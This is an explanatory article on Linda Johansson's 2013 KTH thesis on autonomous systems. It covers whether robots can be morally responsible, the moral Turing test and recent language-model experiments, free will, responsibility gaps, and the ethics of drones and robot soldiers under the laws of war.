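# Linda Johansson's "Autonomous Systems in Society and War: Philosophical Inquiries" (2013)

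## What is the thesis about, and how are its seven papers arranged?

*Autonomous Systems in Society and War* (2013) is a doctoral thesis in philosophy by Linda Johansson of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. It is about the ethics of autonomous systems, which are machines that carry out tasks and choose among actions without step-by-step human control. Most of the thesis concerns robots, especially those that kill in war and those that look after patients. Johansson asks how people ought to use such machines and whether a sufficiently advanced one could be responsible for what it does. Two of the papers address the more general problem of how a society should make decisions about a technology whose effects it cannot yet foresee.

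Like many Swedish doctoral theses, Johansson's is a compilation, with a short introduction followed by articles that stand on their own. There are seven articles, according to *Future of robot warfare poses ethical questions*, a KTH news article about the work. A library catalogue lists the volume at ix + 57 pages. Four of the papers fill 48 pages in their journals, so most of the 57 pages must belong to the introduction. Because each paper has to stand alone, it has its own premises, and one should not assume that a conclusion from one paper is a premise of the next.

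Johansson's thesis is number 43 in the philosophy series in *Dissertations*, KTH's list of theses from its Division of Philosophy. Earlier entries deal with the precautionary principle, radiation protection, traffic safety and workplace surveillance. The division had worked on the ethics of risk and technology for a decade, and a thesis on armed robots fitted that work well.

### The grouping and the papers

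The thesis abstract sorts the papers into three philosophical groups and a fourth that it calls "somewhat aside from the philosophical".

Papers I and II are about the use of military robots. Paper I examines unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones), which humans mostly fly remotely, in light of the laws of war, the international rules on when states may use force and how they may fight. Paper II examines more advanced robots that could replace human soldiers. Both papers recommend revising or adding to the laws of war.

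Paper III forms a group by itself and is about how to make advanced robots behave well. It examines one candidate theory for care robots, the ethics of care, which starts from relationships and the needs of dependent people rather than from general rules or total welfare, as other theories do.

Papers IV and V turn from good behaviour to agency and responsibility. They address two common arguments that a robot could not be responsible, either because it has no consciousness (paper IV) or because it has no free will (paper V).

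Papers VI and VII concern socially disruptive technology, which may change institutions, practices or values in ways that are hard to foresee. Paper VI discusses such technology in general, and its published abstract does not mention robots. Paper VII connects this topic to the rest of the thesis by applying the results of paper VI and of a workshop to autonomous systems.

Five of the papers correspond to journal articles, and their numbering does not follow the order of publication. The oldest is paper VI, *Assessing socially disruptive technological change* (Carlsen, Dreborg and colleagues, 2010), the only one of the five with co-authors. Its six authors are listed alphabetically, with Johansson fifth, so the order does not show who contributed what, and the paper's proposals belong to the group. Two of her co-authors, Marion Godman and Per Wikman-Svahn, also wrote theses in the KTH division.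 Paper IV, *The Functional Morality of Robots*, appeared in October 2010 in the first volume of a new journal. Paper I, *Is it morally right to use unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) in war?* (2011), followed in a special issue on robotics. Paper III, *Robots and the Ethics of Care*, and paper V, *The Pragmatic Robotic Agent*, were published in 2013, the year of the thesis. The thesis abstract gives a subject and a conclusion for papers II and VII, but no title, co-author or place of publication.

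| Paper | Title and authors | Publication | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | *Is it morally right to use unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) in war?* Johansson | *Philosophy & Technology* 24(3), 2011 | What ethical issues do drones raise under the laws of war? | The laws are too wide, and readers with different moral theories may interpret them differently. |
| II | No title in the abstract; on future military robots | Not stated in the abstract | Can the use of autonomous robots undermine the justification for killing in war? | Yes, substantially, if robots replace humans to a high extent. |
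| III | *Robots and the Ethics of Care*, Johansson | *International Journal of Technoethics* 4(1), 2013 | What should "care" mean in the ethics of care, and does the theory suit care robots? | "Ethical care" differs from "natural care", and the theory may be suitable. |
| IV | *The Functional Morality of Robots*, Johansson | *International Journal of Technoethics* 1(4), 2010 | Can a robot be a responsible agent, given the doubts about its consciousness? | Yes, if it passes a moral version of the Turing test. |
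| V | *The Pragmatic Robotic Agent*, Johansson | *Techné* 17(3), 2013 | Can robots have free will in the sense that courts assume in humans? | Autonomy with respect to norms is crucial for robot agency. |
| VI | *Assessing socially disruptive technological change*, Carlsen and colleagues | *Technology in Society* 32(3), 2010 | How can anyone guide decisions on technology that evolves together with society? | By four basic principles, which no method available in 2010 satisfied. |
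| VII | No title in the abstract; on autonomous systems as a disruptive technology | Not stated in the abstract | What follows when one applies paper VI to autonomous systems? | A method for dealing with potentially disruptive technologies. |

### The licentiate thesis of 2011

Two of the seven papers first appeared in Johansson's 2011 thesis for a licentiate, a Swedish research degree roughly halfway to the doctorate. That thesis, *Robots and Moral Agency*, consisted of the drone essay and the essay on functional morality, which became papers I and IV. A philosophy database lists it under Stockholm University, but both KTH and a library record place it at KTH.

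The abstract of the licentiate thesis presents the pair as two sides of machine ethics. The traditional side studies human decisions about whether and how people should develop and use a machine. The newer side studies the machines themselves, their "machine morality, or more precisely, machine agency". Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, makes much the same distinction between robots as tools and robots as agents or "embryonic persons", and points out that the ethical questions differ greatly between the two views.

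Much of the doctoral thesis seems to develop these two essays. Paper II extends the drone essay to robots that do not yet exist. Paper V adds free will to the other essay's discussion of consciousness. Paper III fits neither side neatly, since humans choose the moral theory and the robot then has to act on it. Papers VI and VII have a different origin. Paper VI came from collaborative work on technology assessment and was published before the licentiate thesis, which left it out.

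The doctoral thesis also separates two questions that the licentiate abstract barely distinguished: how to get a machine to behave well, which paper III addresses, and whether a machine can be responsible for its behaviour, which papers IV and V address. A care robot might follow an excellent moral theory without being responsible for its actions, and a robot that was responsible might still behave very badly. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) use a similar definition of robot ethics, with three layers: applied ethics, the moral code that people might program into machines, and ethical reasoning that robots perform themselves.

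*What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006) distinguishes three senses of "ethics in robotics": the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. Johansson's thesis covers the first two. Its abstract doesn't mention the third, although the possibility that a robot could deserve blame seems to raise the question of how people should treat it.

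### Autonomy, agency and functionalism

"Autonomous" has two senses in this literature, and the thesis needs both. In the engineering sense, a system is autonomous to the degree that it carries out its task without a person steering it, so its autonomy can increase without its judgment improving. Johansson gave KTH an example of how autonomy might gradually increase. To save money, an operator who used to control one drone is given two. Because people tend to rely on technology and some decisions have to be very quick, the operator leaves the decision loop and lets the computer take over.

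Moral autonomy is self-government, the capacity to act on norms that one can examine and accept or reject. A robot vacuum cleaner has a fair amount of engineering autonomy but no moral autonomy. A soldier whose officer dictates every movement has almost no freedom of operation but is still fully able to judge that an order is wrong. Paper V's condition, autonomy with respect to norms, fits the moral sense because it concerns how a robot relates to the norms it acts on.

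A writer may start an argument with one sense of "autonomous" and end with the other. A weapon can select its own targets without governing itself in any way that would make blame appropriate. The slip is easy to make because both senses are in established use. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) uses "autonomous weapon systems" for robots that identify and destroy targets without direct human oversight, which is the engineering sense. Asaro's "fully autonomous moral agents" are autonomous in the moral sense. Funk and Coeckelbergh give the word special attention because they expect clearer terms to make practical debate about robots more rational. The title of Johansson's thesis uses the engineering sense loosely, since the drones discussed in paper I were mostly under remote human control.

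A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. Someone is morally responsible for an action if they are a fitting target of praise or blame for it. This differs from causing the action or being legally liable for it. If a faulty sensor sends a drone into a house, the sensor caused the damage and the manufacturer may have to pay for it, but whether anybody deserves blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done. Paper V bases its standard of free will on how courts treat human defendants. A critic could reply that courts have practical reasons for assuming free will, such as keeping order, and that these don't show that anyone is truly blameworthy.

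The conclusion of the functional morality essay differs between abstracts. In the doctoral thesis abstract, robots that pass the test count as "agents", while in the licentiate abstract they count as "moral agents". The journal abstract has the strongest version, that we should hold such a robot morally responsible for its actions. On the definition just given, the second and third versions mean nearly the same thing. The first is weaker, because something can be an agent merely by acting on its surroundings, without being a fit target for blame.

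Functionalism, which the doctoral abstract names as paper IV's approach, is the view that having a mind, or being an agent, depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. A functionalist about pain defines it as the state that injury causes and that leads a creature to protect itself and avoid the source of the injury. On this view, anything in such a state is in pain, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. Most functionalists in the philosophy of mind care about a system's inner organisation as well as its behaviour, so a test that considers only behaviour and stated reasons needs further support, such as the argument that we have nothing else to go on with other people either. Johansson argues along these lines, from the impossibility of deciding who really understands a moral situation.

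The reference list of the doctoral thesis includes John Searle, a classic opponent of this approach, and Daniel Dennett, who is more useful to it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. The answers are perfect, but the person understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), which both of Johansson's theses cite, holds that whether something counts as a person depends in part on the attitude others take towards it.

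### Robot ethics around 2010

Johansson entered robot ethics when the field was still small. Before it took shape, philosophers who wrote on computers and responsibility had mostly asked how to reassign human duties, often after a computer error had injured or killed someone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. The field still seemed to need defending in 2007, when Moor's *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* argued that it was a legitimate and important area of research.

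Several leading figures in the field had come to it indirectly. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) recalled seeing a prominent AI researcher's list of topics where philosophers could help, which included how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen added, "I am not an ethicist!" Sparrow (2010) had first written about hypothetical artificial intelligences as an exercise in applying some new philosophical arguments, and was separately interested in just war theory because Australia kept following the United States into wars. Both interviews appeared in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (Dabringer, 2010), a collection from an Austrian institute for religion and peace. The Austrian army's own press printed it, which suggests that the military had also begun to take an interest.

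Three works in the licentiate's reference list represent the main positions of the time. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued for a "mind-less morality", in which an artificial system can be a moral agent, a source of good or evil, without mental states, free will or responsibility. They accept machines as moral agents by separating agency from responsibility, which Johansson does not do.

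In *Moral Machines* (2008), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen asked how engineers could design machines with "functional morality", a sensitivity to moral considerations that falls short of full moral agency. Machines need this, an article in Philosophy Now explains, because once designers cannot foresee how a system will respond to new inputs, the system itself has to process moral considerations when it selects an action. Johansson uses the same phrase in her essay's title but draws a much stronger conclusion, that a robot that passes her test is responsible for what it does.

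Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Sparrow considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and found that none of them could fairly be blamed. He ruled out the machine because nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it. If Johansson's papers on agency are right, at least some future machines could be candidates for blame.

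## Can a robot be morally responsible for what it does?

Johansson's argument that it can begins with consistency. In *The Functional Morality of Robots*, paper IV of the thesis, Johansson proposes that we judge robots by the criteria we already use for one another. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

1. The criteria for holding someone morally responsible should be the same for robots as for humans.
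2. With humans, we look at how people behave and listen to the reasons they give, to find out whether they understood the situation properly.
3. Nobody can decide who has semantic understanding of a moral situation (a grasp of what the words are about) and who has only syntactic understanding (an ability to handle the words correctly).
4. Therefore, if a robot passes a moral version of the Turing test, we should hold it morally responsible for its actions.

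Under Premise 1, anyone who wants a stricter standard for machines has to name a difference that matters. Saying "it's a robot" isn't enough, because whether being a robot matters is the point in dispute.

Premise 2 is easier to attack. We judge people largely, but not entirely, by their behaviour and stated reasons. Most legal systems exempt a nine-year-old from criminal responsibility, however well the child can explain why stealing is wrong. Courts also ask whether illness, drugs or threats caused a defendant's behaviour.

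Premise 3 fits awkwardly with the functionalism that the thesis abstract ascribes to the paper. If understanding consists only in what a system can do, we can test for it. If it is something more, and hidden, a robot that passes the test may still lack it, and it is unclear why we should resolve that doubt in favour of blame, when a criminal court that is unsure acquits. Premise 3 probably works best as a fallback for readers who reject functionalism, since even they have to admit that they give other people the benefit of the doubt.

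### The uploaded mind, the robot aliens and the Chinese room

Johansson supports the argument with two examples, a human mind that moves into a computer and aliens who are actually robots. In a natural reconstruction of the first, a woman cheats her business partner and then has her mind transferred to a computer. The computer remembers the fraud and gives the same reasons for it that she would have. If we would still blame her, then responsibility doesn't require flesh and neurons. But the mind in the computer developed as a human mind, so the example shows almost nothing about a mind that engineers built from scratch. It also assumes that understanding survives the transfer, which an opponent of functionalism would deny.

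The aliens have no human past, so they avoid the first of these problems. Suppose they trade with us for years, keep most of their promises, quarrel about fairness and apologise when they are wrong. We praise and blame them as we do each other. Then a doctor opens one up and finds circuits. If we would go on blaming them, our earlier blame can't have depended on believing they were biological.

But some discoveries would change our minds. If the doctor found a radio receiver, and an operator on the home planet had dictated every word, we would blame the operator. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up each reply in a stored list. The list for a long conversation would be impossibly large, but few people would say that such a machine understood anything. The alien example shows that what an agent is made of doesn't matter, but how its inside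 is organised still might.

John Searle's Chinese room illustrates the same point. Its operator answers perfectly in Chinese without understanding a word. Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?* notes that sceptics about machine morality often appeal to this thought experiment. In a moral version of the room, the operator would send out sensible verdicts about promises and injuries without knowing that they concerned people.

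Functionalists usually reply that the operator is only one component and, like a single neuron, does not understand Chinese. Any understanding belongs to the whole system of operator, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that an operator who memorised the rulebook would become the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

Johansson could use premise 3 to give a different reply, which doesn't require the room to understand anything. We can't look inside other people and see meaning there either, yet we hold them responsible. Searle's defender can object that we have some extra evidence about people, since each of us knows our own case and other people have brains like ours. This difference is real, but how much it matters depends on whether brains matter to understanding, which is the question the two sides began with.

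### The moral Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version in 2000, with the conversation limited to morality. But a machine could give itself away by reasoning better than a person, so they also described a comparative test in which the judge decides which of two respondents is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

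Allen and his co-authors wanted to measure moral competence, and the human standard seems too low for that. People lie, play favourites and lose their tempers, and nobody wants a machine that does so as often as people do. This objection doesn't apply to Johansson's question about responsibility, since we blame people who do wrong.

Other critics doubt that a conversation is enough to judge by. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test measures how well a system talks about morality, whereas morality is mainly about what one does. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, would replace the test with verification, in which engineers design a system so that its decisions rest on explicit norms others can inspect. By contrast, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends a behavioural test as sufficient for determining whether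 an artificial intelligence acts morally.

Johansson has a partial answer to Thomas and Hussain, since premise 2 mentions behaviour as well as reasons. A robot that spoke well about honesty and then falsified its records would fail. Arnold and Scheutz are harder to answer. Stated reasons are evidence of understanding only if they are connected to why the system acted, and a judge who sees only the output can't check that. People also invent reasons after the fact, so a functionalist can reply that robots are no worse off here. But engineers can examine a robot's internal workings far more directly than a court can examine a defendant's, and it would be odd to ignore what they find.

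### Language models take the test

In 2010 the moral Turing test was a thought experiment. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic version, using OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Some acts did harm, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers picked the best student answer for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first answer.

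American adults (286 in the final analysis) first compared the answers without knowing that a computer had written any. They preferred GPT-4's answers, with a median score of −1.4 for overall quality and −3 for intelligence on a scale from −10 (the computer's answer is better every time) to +10 (the human's answer is better every time). They also rated the computer as more virtuous, fair and trustworthy, but not more compassionate. Only seven had guessed that a computer wrote some of the answers.

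The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them which one. Eighty percent of participants identified it correctly more than half the time. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length as differences. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, much as Allen and his co-authors had feared a good machine might. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the experiment, attributes the preference for GPT-4's answers to their style, which would make that preference poor evidence of moral understanding.

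In a side question, the survey asked how far AI systems should be held responsible for the information they share, and participants gave an average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave an average of only 2.3 when asked how likely it is that a computer could ever become conscious. They seem to treat responsibility and consciousness as separate questions, as paper IV of Johansson's thesis recommends. Some may only have meant that a chatbot causes false beliefs, which is not by itself a reason to blame it.

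The best undergraduate answers were a modest standard of comparison, and a 2025 experiment by Danica Dillion and colleagues used an expert ethicist instead. Participants rated the moral reasoning of GPT-4o, a later model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than the ethicist's, though they could still tell which answers came from the machine, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025).

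Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, studied how such guesses affect people's agreement. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, which were years out of date by the time the paper appeared. New participants then guessed the source of each answer, with a small bonus for correct guesses, and said whether they agreed with it. Participants identified the source 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer. For another group, the researchers disguised the older model's answers by shortening them and adding typing errors. That group identified the source less than 60% of the time, though still more often than chance.

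In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others, participants agreed more with the machine's answers than with the human ones. Yet overall they agreed less with answers they *believed* came from a machine, whatever the actual source. This is a problem for a test that relies on human judges, because Premise 1 requires the same criteria for robots and humans, and judges who know or suspect they are dealing with a robot don't apply the same criteria.

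Neither Aharoni and colleagues nor Garcia and colleagues let the judges converse with the model, and only the disguised answers were meant to imitate a person's. Instructions to imitate a person seem to matter a great deal. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that, in live chats not specifically about morality, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona, and far less often when it wasn't. A current model with a good persona very probably could pass the original moral test too.

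Hardly anyone thinks GPT-4 deserves blame for a bad answer, so a defender of paper IV has to explain why GPT-4's results don't qualify it as morally responsible. The best reply is that ten short paragraphs don't amount to the test. The scenarios also picked out the morally relevant facts, which people normally have to notice for themselves. In a fair test, a machine would be observed for months as it made decisions with consequences, then asked to account for them. This makes the proposal more plausible, but also very different from Turing's game.

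### Free will and the programmer

A robot could understand a situation perfectly and still not be free to act on that understanding. *The Pragmatic Robotic Agent* (paper V) therefore considers free will in the modest sense used in court. It is normally enough that the defendant knew what they were doing and could control it, and a judge doesn't ask whether the laws of physics left the decision open.

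We blame people for actions that originate with them, but it is not obvious that an action can originate with a robot, which somebody else has programmed. Johansson answers that autonomy with respect to norms is crucial for the agency of robots.

Harko Verhagen's computer science thesis *Norm Autonomous Agents* (Stockholm University, 2000) offers one way to spell out this condition. It ranks artificial agents by how much they decide for themselves. A reactive agent only responds to its surroundings. A planning agent chooses how to reach a goal it has been given, and a goal-autonomous agent also chooses among goals. A norm-autonomous agent can also judge whether a goal is legitimate and revise its norms when they conflict.

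Suppose a hospital's delivery robot has a rule against entering patients' rooms uninvited, and it hears someone fall behind a closed door. A planning agent would continue its delivery. A norm-autonomous robot could weigh the patient's privacy against the patient's safety, go in, and defend the decision afterwards. Its programmer gave it the ability to make that decision but didn't make the decision, much like the parents of a grown child. On this reconstruction, an action originates in the robot if the robot could have examined and rejected the norm behind it, wherever the norm came from.

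Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, rejects this kind of step. As Tollon explains in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, she holds that computers are moral entities but never moral agents. They differ from hammers because their makers' intentions are part of how they work. But whatever a computer "intends" comes entirely from its designers and users, and only people have the beliefs and desires that responsibility depends on. In Johnson's example, a traffic light and a traffic officer do the same job, but nobody would say that they are morally the same.

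A functionalist can accept the example but deny that the officer and the light have the same function, since only the officer can wave an ambulance through, explain why, or refuse an improper order. The claim that designers and users together determine what a machine does is also less convincing for a system that learns. Tollon separately objects that Johnson's moral sense of autonomy brings the whole dispute about human free will into a debate that doesn't need it. Paper V's courtroom standard seems to be an attempt to avoid this problem.

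Susan Wolf's android example raises the worry about origin in a purer form. In the passage that *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* discusses, Wolf compares the programmer to a magician with complete control over another person's thoughts and movements. She concludes that we could take only an "objective attitude" to such an android, treating it as something to manage rather than someone to resent or thank. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming continuous control. It uses Alfred Mele's theory that responsibility depends partly on how people acquired their values, and argues that a robot's history would deprive it of autonomy even if it had every capacity of a moral agent.

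Functionalists reply that nobody chooses their starting point. Genes and upbringing gave each of us our first values, and what matters is what we can do with them now. This reply works better against Wolf than against Mele's theory. If engineers installed both a robot's values and the standards by which it reviews them, its review may only confirm what they put there. To be autonomous with respect to its norms, a robot must have a real possibility of coming to a different view. Many engineers would consider that a defect, since they want the robot to keep the norms they gave it.

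The philosopher Christian List makes a similar argument to paper V in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He argues that a system has free will in a "pragmatic" sense if the best explanation of what it does treats it as an agent with intentions, a choice between alternatives and control over the resulting action. He advises against looking instead for a mysterious inner property, randomness in the algorithm or unpredictable behaviour.

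The main difference is that List's conditions, unlike Johansson's, don't mention norms. A chess program might meet List's conditions if the most useful way to predict its moves is to treat it as wanting to win and choosing among its options. But it couldn't assess whether winning was morally right. Johansson's condition is more demanding and, for that reason, closer to what blame requires.

### Would responsible robots close the responsibility gap?

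In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We can fairly blame people for a machine's behaviour only if they could foresee it and had some control over it. A machine that keeps learning in use may come to follow rules that its manufacturer did not write and its operator could not predict. If it then hurts someone, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has the control that blame requires, and the machine itself cannot be blamed either. Robert Sparrow's argument about killer robots has the same structure.

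Matthias's responsibility gap is a problem for Johnson and Wolf, who deny that robots are agents on the grounds that the programmer is in control. The gap arises because the programmer isn't in control, so it would be hard to make both claims about the same machine. This doesn't mean the robot is in control, since it's possible that neither the robot nor anyone else is.

If Johansson is right, a robot that passes the test can itself be held responsible, so there is no responsibility gap. But this applies only to very advanced machines. The gap appears as soon as a system is too complex for people to predict, long before it can weigh norms and answer for its decisions. Papers IV and V don't solve the problem for systems between those two stages.

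A functionalist has two replies to Sparrow's point that nobody can punish a machine. First, we blame the dead even though we can't punish them, so blame doesn't require the ability to punish. Second, if pain and loss are functional states, a robot with the full human range of these states could suffer a punishment, though a robot that only passed a test of behaviour and reasons might not have any of them.

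*Sharing moral responsibility with robots* (2008) took a pragmatic approach to the question before *The Pragmatic Robotic Agent* did. It described responsibility as a mechanism by which a society regulates behaviour. On that view, retraining a robot could serve the same purpose as punishment, provided that the robot learned from it. Retraining would not replace punishment entirely, however, because it is unlikely to satisfy the family of someone the robot has killed. Tollon describes "retribution gaps", cases in which people badly want to punish someone for what a machine did but no human is an appropriate target.

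Sven Nyholm doubts that the responsibility gap is as wide as Matthias and Sparrow suggest. He agrees that automated cars and weapons have a significant kind of agency, but describes it as collaborative, because the machine pursues goals that people set, under the supervision of people who can stop or change it. The useful questions are then who supervises the machine, who can switch it off and who understands how it works, and the answer is usually a human. Johnson and Verdicchio (2019) propose a related idea, "triadic agency", which combines the causal role of an artefact with the intentions of the humans behind it. Their example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which software was essential to the wrongdoing but it was people who intended to deceive.

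Nyholm's description fits the machines in use when Johansson wrote better than hers does, and it remains a good default while a person or company sets the goals and can intervene. Johansson's becomes relevant if a machine starts to set aside the norms it was given, for reasons it can defend. Even then, blaming the robot need not excuse anyone else. If its owner had ignored a warning about it, both could be to blame, just as a soldier who carries out an unlawful order and the officer who gave it can both be to blame.

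## What do drones and autonomous robots change about the ethics of killing in war?

Papers I and II of the thesis are about when people may use machines to kill, leaving aside whether a robot could be to blame. Both start from the laws of war, which treat the decision to go to war separately from the conduct of the fighting, so a state with the right to defend itself can still commit crimes in doing so.

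### What the laws of war allow

*If I Had a Rocket Launcher* explains that the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or a state has to defend itself. Going to war for other traditional reasons, such as territory, revenge and unpaid debts, is now illegal.

During fighting, the rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality, set out in Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), forbids attacks whose side effects on civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attacker may therefore kill civilians knowingly, but not on purpose. *From Protecting Lives to Protecting State* (2019) traces this idea to the doctrine of double effect, which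 sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect even when intending it would be wrong.

Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers whichever side started the war. Lazar (2017) points out that the Protocol gives all combatants the right to take part in hostilities, whatever their cause. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer tried to give this rule a moral basis. On his account, as *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* summarises it, people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten others' lives. Soldiers on both sides threaten each other, so each may kill the other.

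Jeff McMahan and other critics of Walzer reply that someone who shoots at an invader has done nothing to lose the right to life. On their view, the invader has a legal but not a moral right to shoot back. Much of the disagreement over paper II stems from this dispute.

### Does the choice of moral theory decide which strikes are lawful?

Johansson argues in paper I that the laws of war are too wide and that drones, more than any other weapon, may determine which moral theory people use to interpret them. In the abstract of her licentiate thesis, *Robots and Moral Agency*, she suggests only that drones might affect how people interpret the laws.

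An invented strike illustrates how much room the word "excessive" leaves. Four fighters have hidden a rocket launcher beside a farmhouse where five civilians live. If they fire it tonight, they will kill 12 people in a nearby town. A commander can send a drone or a squad of soldiers, and either has a 90% chance of destroying the launcher in time. The drone strike would kill the fighters and, on average, four of the civilians. The raid would kill the fighters and one civilian, but it would cost the lives of five soldiers. The expected deaths are:

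| Option | Town residents | Farmhouse civilians | Fighters | Own soldiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Drone strike | 1.2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Raid | 1.2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 11.2 |

A simple utilitarian, who counts every death equally and wants as few as possible, would send the drone.

A rights-based reading starts from the civilians in the farmhouse, who have done nothing to lose their right to life. Hurka (2014) defends a reading of this general type in *Proportionality and Necessity*. He counts only some kinds of benefit and harm, considers how each came about, and gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces. Suppose that each civilian the attacker kills counts three times as much as each resident the attacker saves, and that the fighters' deaths don't count because they have made themselves liable to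 attack. The drone strike then does 12 units of harm to save 10.8 residents, which is disproportionate. The raid does only 3 units of harm to civilians for the same benefit.

The weight of three is invented, like the rest of the example. The drone strike would pass with any weight below 2.7, and Article 57 does not specify which weight to use or whether sparing five soldiers counts as a military advantage. McMahan discusses the "priority of combatants", a doctrine that allows soldiers to choose tactics that are safer for themselves but more dangerous for civilians. A commander who accepts it will send the drone in many cases where one who rejects it would have to send the squad.

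The theories don't always lead to opposite conclusions. A more careful utilitarian would count the strike's later effects, such as the fear it causes and the recruits it brings to the armed group, and might well decide against it. But this adds another defensible reading of the law, which supports Johansson's claim that the law is too wide.

### Why drones in particular?

Vague rules on proportionality also govern artillery and ordinary bombers, so Johansson needs a reason to single out drones. One possible reconstruction of her reason is that drone crews can't cite danger or lack of time, the excuses that used to hide the choice of ethical theory. A pilot under fire has seconds to decide and may reasonably put survival first, but a drone crew can watch a house for days, count the people in it and wait until the children have left. A crew that strikes with the children still inside is acting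 on someone's decision about how much their lives are worth.

Van der Linden (2016) describes the same technical difference in *Arguments against Drone Warfare*. Unlike a cruise missile crew, a drone crew can follow a target in detail for long periods. It can also reassess the target just before firing.

It is less clear which theory fits the use of drones best, though drones may make the choice more visible. American officials have often defended drones by pointing to their results. Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, said in 2011 that they were probably the most precise weapons in the history of warfare, which fits a reading based on counting deaths. But in 2013 the White House published a standard for strikes outside war zones that required "near certainty" that no non-combatants would be hurt. This is much stricter than proportionality and closer to a rights-based reading, though Van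 der Linden thinks the administration mostly ignored it.

An interpretation based on counting deaths also needs reliable counts. KTH's article on the thesis gives an estimate of 2,200 to 3,300 people killed by drones in Pakistan since 2004, including 400 civilians, but also a Pakistani defence ministry figure of only 67 civilians killed since 2008. Van der Linden's figures for 2009 alone put the civilian share of deaths between 14% and 45%, depending on whether one uses the low or high estimates. One difficulty is that in "signature strikes" the United States attacked unidentified men because their behaviour fitted the profile of a militant. If the profile is wrong, a civilian's death may be recorded as a military success.

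### Do drones make war more likely?

Paper I also warns that drones can lower the threshold for starting a war. Because they reduce casualties on the side that owns them, they can make war seem free of risk, "much like a computer game".

The American drone campaign in Pakistan seems to fit this prediction. Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, reports 10 attacks there from 2004 to 2007, 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010. Van der Linden argues that the public paid little attention because no American soldiers were dying. He makes a similar point about Libya in 2011, where President Obama announced an intervention without seeking approval from Congress, partly because it needed no ground troops.

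Johansson told KTH that robots also make it easier to wage a "secret war", with little transparency and few troops. The Pakistan campaign was a covert CIA programme, and the administration refused to discuss key aspects of it. Secrecy makes the low threshold a worse problem, since voters can't object to a war they don't know about.

Not all the evidence supports Johansson's argument that drones lower the threshold for using force. The number of drone attacks in Pakistan had fallen to 27 by 2013, even as the technology kept improving, so politics evidently matters too. Air power and cruise missiles had also made war safer for rich countries before drones continued the trend. NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo caused no American combat deaths, and the United States had not yet armed its Predator drones. A lower threshold might even be welcome in a few cases, such as an intervention to stop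 a massacre that other states would otherwise ignore. Still, a government that can kill abroad without risking its own people has lost one strong reason to hesitate, which is enough to sustain the threshold argument.

### Paper II: can robots undermine the justification for killing?

The abstract of *Autonomous Systems in Society and War* gives paper II's conclusion about replacing humans "to a high extent" but not the argument for it. KTH's article contains a clue to the reasoning. One could argue, it explains, that robots have no right to defend themselves because they are in no danger of losing their lives, and Johansson asks whether they have therefore lost the right to kill human soldiers. On that basis, one can reconstruct the argument as follows:

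1. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers because the enemy threatens their lives.
2. A robot has no life to lose, so it can't kill in self-defence.
3. If a state replaces nearly all its soldiers with robots, enemy soldiers threaten hardly any of its people on the battlefield.
4. Therefore the usual justification no longer covers most of the killing that the state does.

The qualification "to a high extent" matters. A single robot that protects a platoon is defending people who are in danger, so its use raises no special difficulty. The difficulty grows as robots replace the soldiers, leaving fewer people in danger to defend.

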